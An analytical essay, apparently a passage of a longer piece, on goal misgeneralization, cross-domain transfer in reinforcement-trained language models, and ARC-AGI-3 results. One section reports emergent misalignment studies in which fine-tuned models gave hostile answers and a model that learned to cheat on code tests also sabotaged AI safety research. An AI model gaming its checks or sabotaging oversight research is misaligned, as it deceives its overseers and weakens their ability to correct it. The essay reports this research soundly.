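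When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully. To find out whether the agent was heading for the wall or just going right, they made the wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through every time.

*CoinRun* (2023) reports a later version of the experiment, in which an agent trained in the usual way still got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. This was only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which got it in 55.50%. An agent running to the right often touches the coin by accident, and the small difference might come from the first agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

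The reward was written correctly, but getting the coin and going right earned the same reward in every training level, so training didn't determine which goal the agent would learn. Going right was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, which they define as an agent earning little reward in a new setting because it competently pursues something else. To distinguish this from incompetence, they compare how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if the agent were following fixed responses with no goal. In a small grid world, they calculated a probability of over 99.9% that an agent heading for the wrong square was pursuing a goal, and about 7% for an agent that got stuck when its starting point changed.

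In one of their mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 cases. People might disagree about which object was the right one, since the training never distinguished colour from shape. Someone would have to tell the agent whether colour or shape mattered, as B claims.

A small change to the training levels can help if someone foresees the problem. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of them greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough to make agents go for the coin wherever it was. The 2023 paper also describes an algorithm, ACE, that trained on the original levels and then continued to learn in the changed ones without any reward information. The paper reports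 that ACE learned to go for the coin. If that result holds more widely, a system could sometimes detect that its goal had become ambiguous without a person pointing it out.

In one experiment, an agent played a game in which it earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. It behaved as if collecting keys were a goal in itself.

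In a sense this is a new end that no person chose, which counts against the simplest version of C. But the agent didn't compare keys with chests and decide that keys were more worthwhile. It may never have had the goal of opening chests, in which case it had no goal to revise. A defender of C can reasonably reply that C concerns ends a system adopts for a reason, and that training gave this agent its end by accident.

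### Agents that start with general knowledge

KataGo and the Atari and CoinRun agents learned only from their own games. For systems like these, the experiments support much of A and B. Good performance in training was a poor predictor of what the system would do after a small change, and people often fixed the problem by adding examples that showed what mattered.

The CoinRun result doesn't show that a general-purpose model would do the same, because such a model starts with prior knowledge. The CoinRun agent had no information that players of such games usually collect coins. A language model has been trained on text about many games in which they do, so it might go for the coin even if the coin was always on the right during training. It might also learn the agent's shortcut, since the reward would still not distinguish getting the coin from going right. Finding out which it would do requires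 an experiment on such a model.

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) provides some related evidence. The system, announced in November 2025, is a version of the language model Gemini that plays three-dimensional video games. It receives images of the screen and an instruction such as "gather wood", and controls the game with a keyboard and mouse. DeepMind trained it on seven commercial games and three research environments, mainly with recordings of people playing and then with reinforcement learning.

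The team tested SIMA 2 in two games it had not trained on, Minecraft and ASKA, a Viking survival game released in June 2024. In both, its success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than that of SIMA 1, an earlier agent that also trained on many games but was not built on Gemini. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 managed 26 of 50 kinds of task, while SIMA 1 managed only two, digging up dirt and fighting a spider. In a third unfamiliar game, SIMA 2 worked out how to use a new suction tool from the words "absorb" and "hold" on the screen.

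People who had never played the two test games completed about 32% of a sample of tasks in ASKA and 19% in Minecraft on their first attempts. The team thinks SIMA 2 is approaching this level, but warns against reading too much into the comparison. People more often ran out of time, while the agent more often failed because it explored badly. People also learned the games within two or three tasks, so they were no longer beginners on later ones.

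General knowledge alone was not enough to play the games well. Without training on gameplay, the smaller Gemini model that SIMA 2 was built from succeeded at only 3.2% of tasks in the ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%. The improvement over SIMA 1 doesn't show exactly how much Gemini's knowledge contributed, because the two agents' training also differed in other ways. But SIMA 2 clearly carried some skills into games with new menus, graphics and rules, which no one would have expected from the Breakout results.

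In these tests, people gave SIMA 2 its goals through instructions, whereas ARC-AGI-3, a newer set of games, comes without instructions. In a further experiment, the team used other copies of Gemini to propose tasks and to score videos of the agent's attempts from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. On a fixed list of tasks in ASKA, the agent learned from these scores until it passed 50 on all of them, sometimes outperforming recorded human players. People didn't have to demonstrate the tasks, but they wrote the prompts that told Gemini what sort of task to propose, and adjusted its scoring to agree with human preferences. Because Gemini did the scoring, the improvement is partly relative to Gemini's own standards.

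Learning to play games made SIMA 2 worse at some other tasks. The team had mixed ordinary Gemini training data with the gameplay to limit this, but SIMA 2 still scored 8.4% lower than the original model on a coding test, 15.4% lower on a mathematics test and 19.5% lower on a science test.

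## Experiments on transfer between domains in language models

SIMA 2 got worse at mathematics while learning to play video games. In another experiment, a much smaller language model got better at algebra after training on games. Both are cases of transfer, so for general-purpose models part A of the claim depends on which domains training elsewhere helps, which it harms, and why.

### How one objective covers many tasks

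In pre-training, a language model only predicts the next word, but predicting different texts takes different skills. After "The capital of Peru is", the model needs a fact, and after "47 + 38 =", it needs arithmetic. Near the end of a detective story, when the inspector is about to name the murderer, having followed the clues would help the model predict the name.

Training slightly rewards even rarely used skills. A model that can't add might spread its guesses over 100 possible answers, giving the right one a probability of 0.01, for a loss of 4.6. A model that can add has a loss near zero. If sums make up one in a million predictions, learning to add lowers the average loss by less than 0.000005. But a trillion predictions would include a million sums, and each would adjust the weights towards addition. Pre-training is therefore like training Baxter's learner, except that nobody sorts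 the text into tasks.

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, showed how much a model could pick up from a few worked examples of a task in its input. Given the examples and a new case, GPT-3 continued the pattern without any change to its weights. When tested on addition, it got all the two-digit problems right and about 80% of the three-digit ones, but only about a quarter of the four-digit ones. The researchers searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit problems and found only 17, so GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers. The drop on longer numbers suggests that it had learned a method that only partly worked. It's hard to tell whether GPT-3 learned anything new from the examples or only used them to identify which of its existing skills to apply.

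### Reinforcement learning with checked answers

Most recent experiments on transfer start with a pre-trained model and train it further by reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, use a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, eight in their mathematics experiments. The answers differ because the model picks each word partly at random.
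2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and usually gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.
3. The algorithm calculates each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. Training makes the words in answers with a positive advantage more likely and the words in the others less likely. A cap limits how far one update can go.

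Suppose two of the eight answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has only a 0.8% chance of solving it at least once in eight. The method therefore works best on problems the model can already solve sometimes.

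People choose the questions and decide what counts as a correct answer, but they don't have to specify how to reach it.

### Training on one subject and testing on others

Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, wrote over 100 programs that generate problems and check the answers, and used these programs to train a 3-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Training on games raised the model's algebra score from 23.8% to 45.6%. Training on algorithmic problems instead raised algebra to 52.9% and geometry from 0.8% to 23.2%. But after training on games or algebra, the model scored about two percentage points lower on ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids.

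In a related test, training on a set of games raised the score on a game outside the set from zero to only 3.3%. If the model had mainly learned about games, we would expect it to improve more on that game than in algebra. It may have learned something useful for many kinds of problem, such as working in steps, or it may just have learned to present its answers properly.

A model's training method can matter as much as the subject it trains on. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics in different ways. One copy learned by reinforcement learning with checked answers, and another by supervised fine-tuning, imitating solutions written by a larger model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

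| Test | Before | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |

Both copies became much better at mathematics, science and planning, but the one that imitated solutions got worse at the other three tests. Reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of answers the model already gives, whereas imitation pushes it towards another model's wording. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly affected words that connect steps in an argument, such as "but" and "so", while imitation also affected many words unrelated to the task. SIMA 2 learned largely from recordings of people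 playing, which may partly explain why it lost skills elsewhere.

A model can also learn to use a tool in one domain and then use it in others. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5 models a program for running code. The standard model with 7 billion parameters averaged 44.7% without the tool on three tests of science and general questions. With the tool but no practice, its average fell to 38.7%. A version that had practised using the tool only on mathematics problems averaged 53.2%. Noticing when a calculation would help is useful in physics and biology as well as mathematics, although the content of the questions differs.

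### Why some subjects gain more than others

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation, which means predicting what a program will do without running it. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time, then tested them on all six. Scores in mathematics, code and science improved even when the training came from another domain, but scores in logic, tables and simulation improved little unless the model trained on that domain.

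Their explanation is that Qwen's pre-training included a lot of mathematics, code and science. A model that has read many worked solutions can already solve some problems, and practice at careful reasoning in any subject may help it do so more reliably. It has less knowledge to draw on in domains it has rarely encountered, so it must learn new skills there.

One way to test this is to give the model from before reinforcement learning more attempts. If it solves a problem with probability *p* each time, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

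1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

In a further experiment, Cheng and colleagues trained models on all six domains together. On a hard mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter model from before this training matched the trained one when both had 64 attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem only 2% of the time has about a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, so this result suggests that training had mostly made existing abilities more reliable. On "zebra puzzles", in which the solver deduces who has what from a list of clues, the earlier model did not catch up, so training seems to have added an ability. However, the trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its earlier version in mathematics too.

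Coverage in pre-training can't be the whole explanation. Cheng and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis, and testing it properly would require knowing how much of each domain Qwen's data contained. They also found that training on other domains improved scores more on easy mathematics and coding tests than on hard ones, so some of the difference between domains may reflect difficulty.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, emphasise the similarity between domains instead. Mathematics and code both proceed by exact steps, whereas legal, medical and financial questions often require someone to interpret incomplete or conflicting information. When they used reinforcement learning to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 40,000 mathematics problems, its mathematics scores rose by 3.1 percentage points. Its scores in other domains fell by 1.8 points overall, with gains in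 coding but losses in law, medicine and finance. Legal and medical writing is plentiful on the internet, so if transfer depended only on how well the pretraining data covered a domain, scores in law and medicine should have risen too. However, this small model had already learned to reason by imitating a much larger one, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to draw out. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points elsewhere from the same kind of training.

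The same researchers compared 18 published models before and after reinforcement learning. On average, the models gained 2.9 points in the domains they had trained on and lost 3.2 in others. I would not put much weight on these averages, because eight of the 18 got worse even in their own domains. A coding model with 7 billion parameters lost 23.3 points outside coding, while a 14-billion-parameter model from the same series gained 24.3.

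Some large gains and losses in test scores may come from how models present their answers. Li and colleagues trained two versions of a Qwen2.5 model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The base version, which had only been pre-trained, saw its score on coding tests fall from 67.5% to 29.6%. The score of the version already trained to follow instructions fell only from 72.9% to 70.5%. The researchers suggest that mathematics and coding need different kinds of reasoning, but that doesn't explain why the second version lost so little. The base version may still have been able to write correct programs but stopped giving them in a usable form.

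Training on code raised the base version's score on zebra puzzles from 0.3% to 31.2%, but the instruction-following version had scored 31.5% without that training. Both versions came from the same pre-trained model, so code training may mainly have taught the base version to give answers in a format the test could score.

Nearly all the controlled experiments also used Qwen models or models derived from them. This is a problem because Qwen models may respond to training differently from other families. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random, while other families showed a much weaker effect. In Stojanovski and colleagues' experiments, practice on generated mathematics problems raised a Qwen model's score on a standard test by 9.7 points, but a Llama model's by only 1.1.

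### Changing the questions and the reward separately

Models that train on mathematics are usually rewarded for answers that have been checked as correct. Models that train on conversation usually receive scores from a reward model, a network that has learned from human preferences to rate a whole response without seeing a correct answer. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the questions and the reward by training copies of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. Each copy trained on 5,000 prompts, which were competition mathematics, questions from the web (mostly about science and technology), or ordinary chat requests.

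| Training prompts | Reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Web questions | Checked answers | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

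Each conversation score is the percentage of comparisons a model won against a reference model, as judged by another language model. When a different judge scored some of the same models, all the scores were lower, but the model trained on chat still did best.

Every copy improved at mathematics by about the same amount, including the one that trained only on chat and never saw a correct answer. Better formatting explains little of this, because only 1.8% of the model's answers to the mathematics test before training had correct reasoning in the wrong format. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to between 19.6% and 21.6% in the four copies that Yin and colleagues analysed. Training on a thousand chat prompts produced more than half of the improvement in mathematics, which makes it more likely that the training drew out an ability the model already had. The researchers found a similar pattern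 in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Conversation, by contrast, improved most when the prompts were open-ended and a reward model did the scoring. Scoring by checking answers gave much worse results, whatever the prompts were. People can't write down everything that makes advice to a friend good, the way they can write down what makes the answer to a sum correct. The reward model learned what makes a response good from many human comparisons, so nobody had to list what matters for each request.

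### Does reasoning depend on knowledge and exact feedback?

The strongest recent case for A comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests that grew out of Chollet's work. Its technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) argues that current systems can reliably automate tasks when two conditions hold:

- The pre-training data cover the domain well enough.
- The task provides feedback that a program can verify.

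*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) repeats an earlier argument that language models' ability to reason is tied to their knowledge in a way that people's is not. It adds that the models are still bound to task-specific training, but now learn the reasoning steps for a task as well as its answers. On this view, progress in a new field depends on someone paying to collect data and build tools to check answers.

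GRPO makes both conditions plausible. A model rarely produces a right answer to reinforce without some knowledge of the domain, and the algorithm needs a checker to identify right answers. The zebra puzzle results are also consistent with these conditions. Models trained mainly on mathematics and science scored at most 1.2% on the puzzles, while Cheng and colleagues' models, which were trained on such puzzles, scored 39.4% and 45.2%.

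But the experiment with chat prompts shows that a model can improve at mathematics through training that gives no exact feedback. Checked answers helped more on the hardest competition problems, where the model trained on mathematics scored 14.3% and the one trained on chat scored 11.7%. Exact feedback may therefore matter more for reaching the limits of a model's ability than for transferring skills it already has.

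The contrast with people also seems overstated. A good mathematician with no knowledge of law would not reason well about a contract. The important difference may be that she could learn the relevant law from much less material than a model needs. This would fit Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning, but it is weaker than the claim that human reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge.

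*ARC Prize 2025* also describes CompressARC, a system that solved 20% of a set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without pre-training. It starts from random weights for each puzzle and trains only on that puzzle. Machine reasoning therefore doesn't always require broad knowledge of a domain, though people designed this system for such puzzles.

Later models have made it harder to argue that language models' reasoning is tied to familiar domains. The best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, but in September the ARC Prize Foundation reported 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark's games avoid language, cultural symbols and similarity to existing games, so a model that could reason only in familiar domains should have struggled. The argument could still be right if Astra was trained on many similar games, which outsiders can't easily rule out because they don't know what was in the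 training data.

### What counts as a new domain

Researchers usually use "out of domain" to mean that a test was outside the model's latest stage of training. The model that did better at algebra after practising games hadn't practised algebra in that stage, but it had almost certainly seen a great deal of it in pre-training. These experiments therefore measure how practice in one domain affects performance in another, not how a model copes with a domain it has never encountered.

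It is easier to check that a test question is new to a model than to check that its domain is new. Researchers can keep questions private or generate new ones, as Stojanovski and colleagues did, but a new equation still belongs to algebra. Searching the training data for exact copies of test questions, as OpenAI did for GPT-3, also doesn't show whether the domain is new, and few outsiders can search that data. Outsiders also can't estimate how far the test inputs differ from the training data, as Ben-David and colleagues' bound requires, without a sample of that data.

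Even private test questions may resemble a model's training data. During a test on ARC puzzles, Gemini 3 received grids of numbers and began to reason about a green target and a magenta pattern. Green and magenta are the colours for 3 and 6 in ARC puzzles, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as strong evidence that the training data contained many such puzzles. Developers can also ask a model to invent new puzzles, check its solutions and train it on the correct ones. If the model trains on millions of these, a private puzzle might differ only slightly from one it has practised.

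To keep their games distinct, the designers of ARC-AGI-3 asked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If two games each need a 1,000-line solution but a single 900-line program solves both, the games probably count as too similar. The same idea could define how new a domain is to a model, as the length of the extra program it would need given what it has already learned. Nobody can measure that length for a large network, but the definition makes novelty a matter of degree. Goertzel's "closed-scope" version of A is then even harder to test, because no clear line separates familiar domains from new ones.

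### When narrow training changes apparent aims

Narrow training can also affect a model's apparent goals. In *Emergent Misalignment*, published in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security flaw. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, about 20% of its answers were hostile or harmful, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions.

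The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant's code was the same, so the flawed code alone did not cause the effect. The model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant would secretly give a user bad code, and then answered other questions as that assistant might.

In 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues also produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice about dangerous sports. It appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters. Researchers at OpenAI produced it by reinforcement learning as well as by imitation. They also found a pattern of activity inside the model, linked to morally questionable characters, that helped control the behaviour. Training on a few hundred harmless examples reversed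 most of the effect.

Later in 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar result for reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Once a model had learned to cheat on the tests that checked its code, it also became more likely to sabotage research on AI safety. When the instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated, but the wider effect largely went away. In this experiment and the one with the security class, the effect on other domains depended on what the behaviour implied about the assistant's intentions.

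As with the agent that collected useless keys, training produced aims that nobody chose. The model didn't arrive at them through reflection, so these results aren't good evidence of goal revision. The hostile aims extended much further beyond the training task than the aim of collecting keys did, but it is unclear to what extent they were aims at all, since most of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers to the selected questions were not hostile. A model that gives a villain's answers to some questions may be continuing a pattern learned from stories, without having adopted a goal that would guide its actions over a long task.

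## Tests in which the system is not told the goal

In the transfer experiments, each question stated the task, such as solving an equation or writing a program. ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, does not state the goal. The player has to work out what counts as winning as well as how to win, so the games test part B of the claim more directly.

### What the player sees and does

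In each of the 135 games, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. Completing a level leads to the next one, and the public games have between six and ten levels.

According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers wanted players to rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and the difference between things that pursue goals and things that don't. They left out words, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine earlier lessons in new ways.

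An AI system receives each grid as text. It learns from its prompt which actions are available, that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what winning involves. The people who tested the games got the same information, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

### How a player can work out the goal

The public game ls20 uses only the four arrow keys. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) describe the game in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*. The first level contains what they call a key, an exit door and a transformer, which changes the key's shape. All three appear on the screen as plain coloured shapes. A bar gets shorter with each move, and when it runs out the level starts again.

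Suppose a player presses a few arrows and learns how to move. She goes to the door, and nothing happens. Later she crosses the transformer and notices that another shape on the screen has changed. She goes back to the door, and this time the level ends. She now has good reason to think the goal is to give the key the right shape and then leave, though she may need another level to be sure that the shape mattered.

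The second level adds objects that refill the bar. From the third level, the key's colour matters too, so a player who has learned only about shape will find the door stays shut. Langosco and colleagues' maze agent needed someone to tell it whether colour or shape mattered, but a player of ls20 can find out by trying the door and seeing whether it opens.

Six of the 13 people who tried ls20 in ARC Prize's study completed all seven levels. A program pressing keys at random has a 1 in 355 chance of completing the first level. The designers accepted some luck in first levels but aimed to keep that chance below 1 in 10,000 in later ones.

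### Why the score counts actions

A program can complete many levels without being told the goal or working it out. Rudakov and colleagues showed this on a preview of the benchmark, which had six games and 52 levels. Their program divides the picture into patches of a single colour and ranks them by how likely they are to be buttons or other useful objects. It keeps a map of every screen it has reached and every action it has tried there. Once it has tried every promising action on the current screen, it takes the shortest known route to a screen with promising actions left to try.

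This program has no training and carries nothing over from one level to the next, but it completed a median of 30 of the 52 levels across five eight-hour runs. (The version entered in the official competition had a bug and did worse on the private games, but still came third.) But the search needed a great many moves, and each game allowed up to 96,000. With a limit of 4,000 moves per game, it completed 19 levels, compared with nine for random play. It failed where the number of possible screens was too large, as in ls20 from the third level onwards.

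ARC Prize therefore scores systems by how many actions they need. It tested each game on about ten members of the public and kept the game only if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt. The baseline for a level, *h*, is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. As ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* explains, a system that completes the level in *a* actions scores

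(*h*/*a*)<sup>2</sup>,

up to a maximum of 115%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can think for as long as it likes. One that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and a search that took 100 times as many would score 0.01%. In practice, ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times as many actions as the human median.

Later levels count for more because each level's weight is its number. The weights of ls20's seven levels add up to 28, so a system that matched the baseline on the first three levels and completed no others would score 6/28, or about 21%. If it took twice as many actions on those levels, it would score about 5%.

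The baseline is demanding because it leaves out everyone who got stuck. ARC Prize describes its games as 100% solvable by humans, but this means only that at least two people finished each one. In its data on the 25 public games, players completed every level in 145 of 342 attempts, or about 42%. The online commenter momom2 compared the claim to p-hacking, the practice of adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. This is a fair criticism of the 100% claim. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score about 48% on the public games. The criticism matters less when comparing AI systems with each other, since they all face the same baseline.

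### How early models failed

ARC Prize publishes 25 of the games as demonstrations and keeps the rest private. It uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and another 55 for its competition. The private games are harder and have different mechanics, which makes practising on the public ones less useful.

On the semi-private games in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.10%. Slowness alone can't explain results this low, because a system that completed every level just before the cutoff would score about 4%. A system would score roughly 0.5% if it completed only the first level, at the baseline pace, in one in seven games like ls20.

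Two later models did no better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. To find out why, ARC Prize examined 160 replays of these models on the public games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common types of failure:

- **The model noticed what an action did but not what it was for.** In the game cd82, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern in the corner of the screen. By its sixth move, Opus 4.7 had seen that one key turned the bucket and another applied paint. It never concluded that it should use them to copy the pattern.
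- **The model mistook the game for a familiar one.** GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as Breakout and wasted its moves on that theory.
- **The model completed a level without understanding why.** In ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to match and push shapes. It kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

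The bucket example is the clearest failure of goal inference because the model had found the means to reach the goal and failed only to identify the goal. The ka59 example shows that completing a level is weak evidence that a system has understood the goal.

ARC Prize used AI coding tools to compare the models' reasoning with a written solution for each game, and people then checked the findings. The scored runs didn't show GPT-5.5's reasoning, so for that model ARC Prize analyzed separate runs designed to output it. The failures in those runs may not exactly match the ones in the scored runs.

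### The dispute over what a model may remember

A harness is the software around a model that passes it observations, carries out its actions and controls what it remembers. ARC Prize's official harness gives every model the same simple interface, with no tools, and lets the model carry forward any notes it includes in its replies. In July 2026, OpenAI argued that this setup caused much of its models' confusion.

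OpenAI's models write out private reasoning before replying. The official harness discarded this reasoning after every action, so a model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 42 grids. People need about 50 actions for the sixth level of one public game, vc33, so a model could lose the record of the start of a level before finishing it.

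OpenAI then ran GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but forgetting is a plausible explanation for the lower one. ARC Prize had seen GPT-5.5 switch between Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi as explanations of a single game, as a player might if it couldn't remember why it had dropped its last idea. Opus 4.7's tendency to stick to a wrong theory is harder to explain by forgetting.

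ARC Prize kept its harness simple because a person who designs a harness for particular games can build in some of the strategy, and the score then partly measures the designer's intelligence. It had asked researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested them on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of the game tr87 from 0.0% to 97.1%, but on bp35 the model scored 0.0% with or without it. As an extreme demonstration, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

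François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted OpenAI's point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he objected to harnesses made for the benchmark but not to general settings available to all of a company's customers, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

His distinction also matters for part B, because if a harness contains advice about how to play, a person has told the model some of what matters. Keeping a model's own reasoning from one move to the next gives it no new information about the game, and it makes the comparison with people fairer in one respect, since human players remember their plans.

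### Scores in July and September 2026

On the semi-private games with the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which calls the official harness "Standard". Astra scored 99.9% on the same games when ARC Prize tested it with a "Provider Adapter" harness, which keeps the model's private reasoning and uses compaction.

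People have often compared these numbers wrongly. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the models used different harnesses. The earlier claim that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Opus 5 by 38.3% to 30.2% was worse, because the games differed too. Even the comparison between those two models on the official harness is uncertain. The Decoder reports a dispute about whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features available for Claude.

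Results from the two harnesses suggest that Astra's main difficulty was retaining what it had worked out. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) compares runs on the 25 public games, of which Astra completed 12 with the Standard harness and all 25 with the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, it later lost track of 55 of the 221 important rules it had correctly identified, or about 25%, compared with four of 132, or 3%, with the Provider Adapter. The published records for the Provider Adapter contain less of the model's reasoning, so the two rates are not strictly comparable, but the difference is large.

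It is less clear which feature of the Provider Adapter helped most. On the semi-private games, with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% with the Standard harness and 96.7% with the Provider Adapter. There should have been little private reasoning to keep at that setting, so much of the improvement may have come from how the Provider Adapter handled the history.

Astra also learned the games in fewer actions than people did. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, it beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to keep distinguishing people from AI. Astra's notes were unusually compact, and in one game it invented a shorthand for the length of each moving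 part and the order in which to change them.

ARC Prize tries to exclude systems prepared specifically for the benchmark, but its report on Astra doesn't discuss whether OpenAI had trained the model on similar games. Liu and colleagues' data allow a weak check for memorisation of the public games, since a model that had memorised a game might describe its rules before seeing them take effect. Astra did this for 9.3% of the rules with the Standard harness and 5.6% with the Provider Adapter, while people did it for 4.0%. Among the other AI systems in the study, the figure ranged from 7.3% to 13.2%. Liu and colleagues warn that describing a rule early doesn't prove memorisation, because a player can sometimes guess a rule from the opening screen. Low rates also don't rule out training on similar games, which might improve how a model explores without revealing any particular rule.

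### How people explore

In a study published in October 2026, Liu and colleagues asked paid participants to talk continuously as they played the public games, to find out what they were thinking. They analysed 144 successful games by 64 people and compared them with published runs by language models, including 119 successful runs with specially built harnesses.

People sometimes inferred a goal quickly. In tu93, one participant decided by the 14th action that the goal was to reach a green spot, and got there after the 23rd. But in cn04, another participant was unsure how two red endpoints should meet, tried several arrangements, and understood the goal only after completing the level.

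People and models both spent most of their actions pursuing a goal, often while also trying to learn something. They differed more in how they gathered information. About 41% of people's information-gathering actions explored something unfamiliar without a definite hypothesis, compared with 11% of the models'. One participant, for example, said they didn't know what some new purple objects were, then clicked on them and tried making another piece jump over them. The real difference may be smaller, though, because 35.5% of the models' information-gathering actions combined several purposes, which was very rare for people.

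The pattern was similar when players didn't know the goal. When unsure of the goal, models named at least one possibility on 79 of 83 occasions, whereas people did so on 36 of 57. The models seem to have searched for evidence about particular goals, while people were more willing to look around first. Looking around can be useful when none of the goals that come to mind is right.

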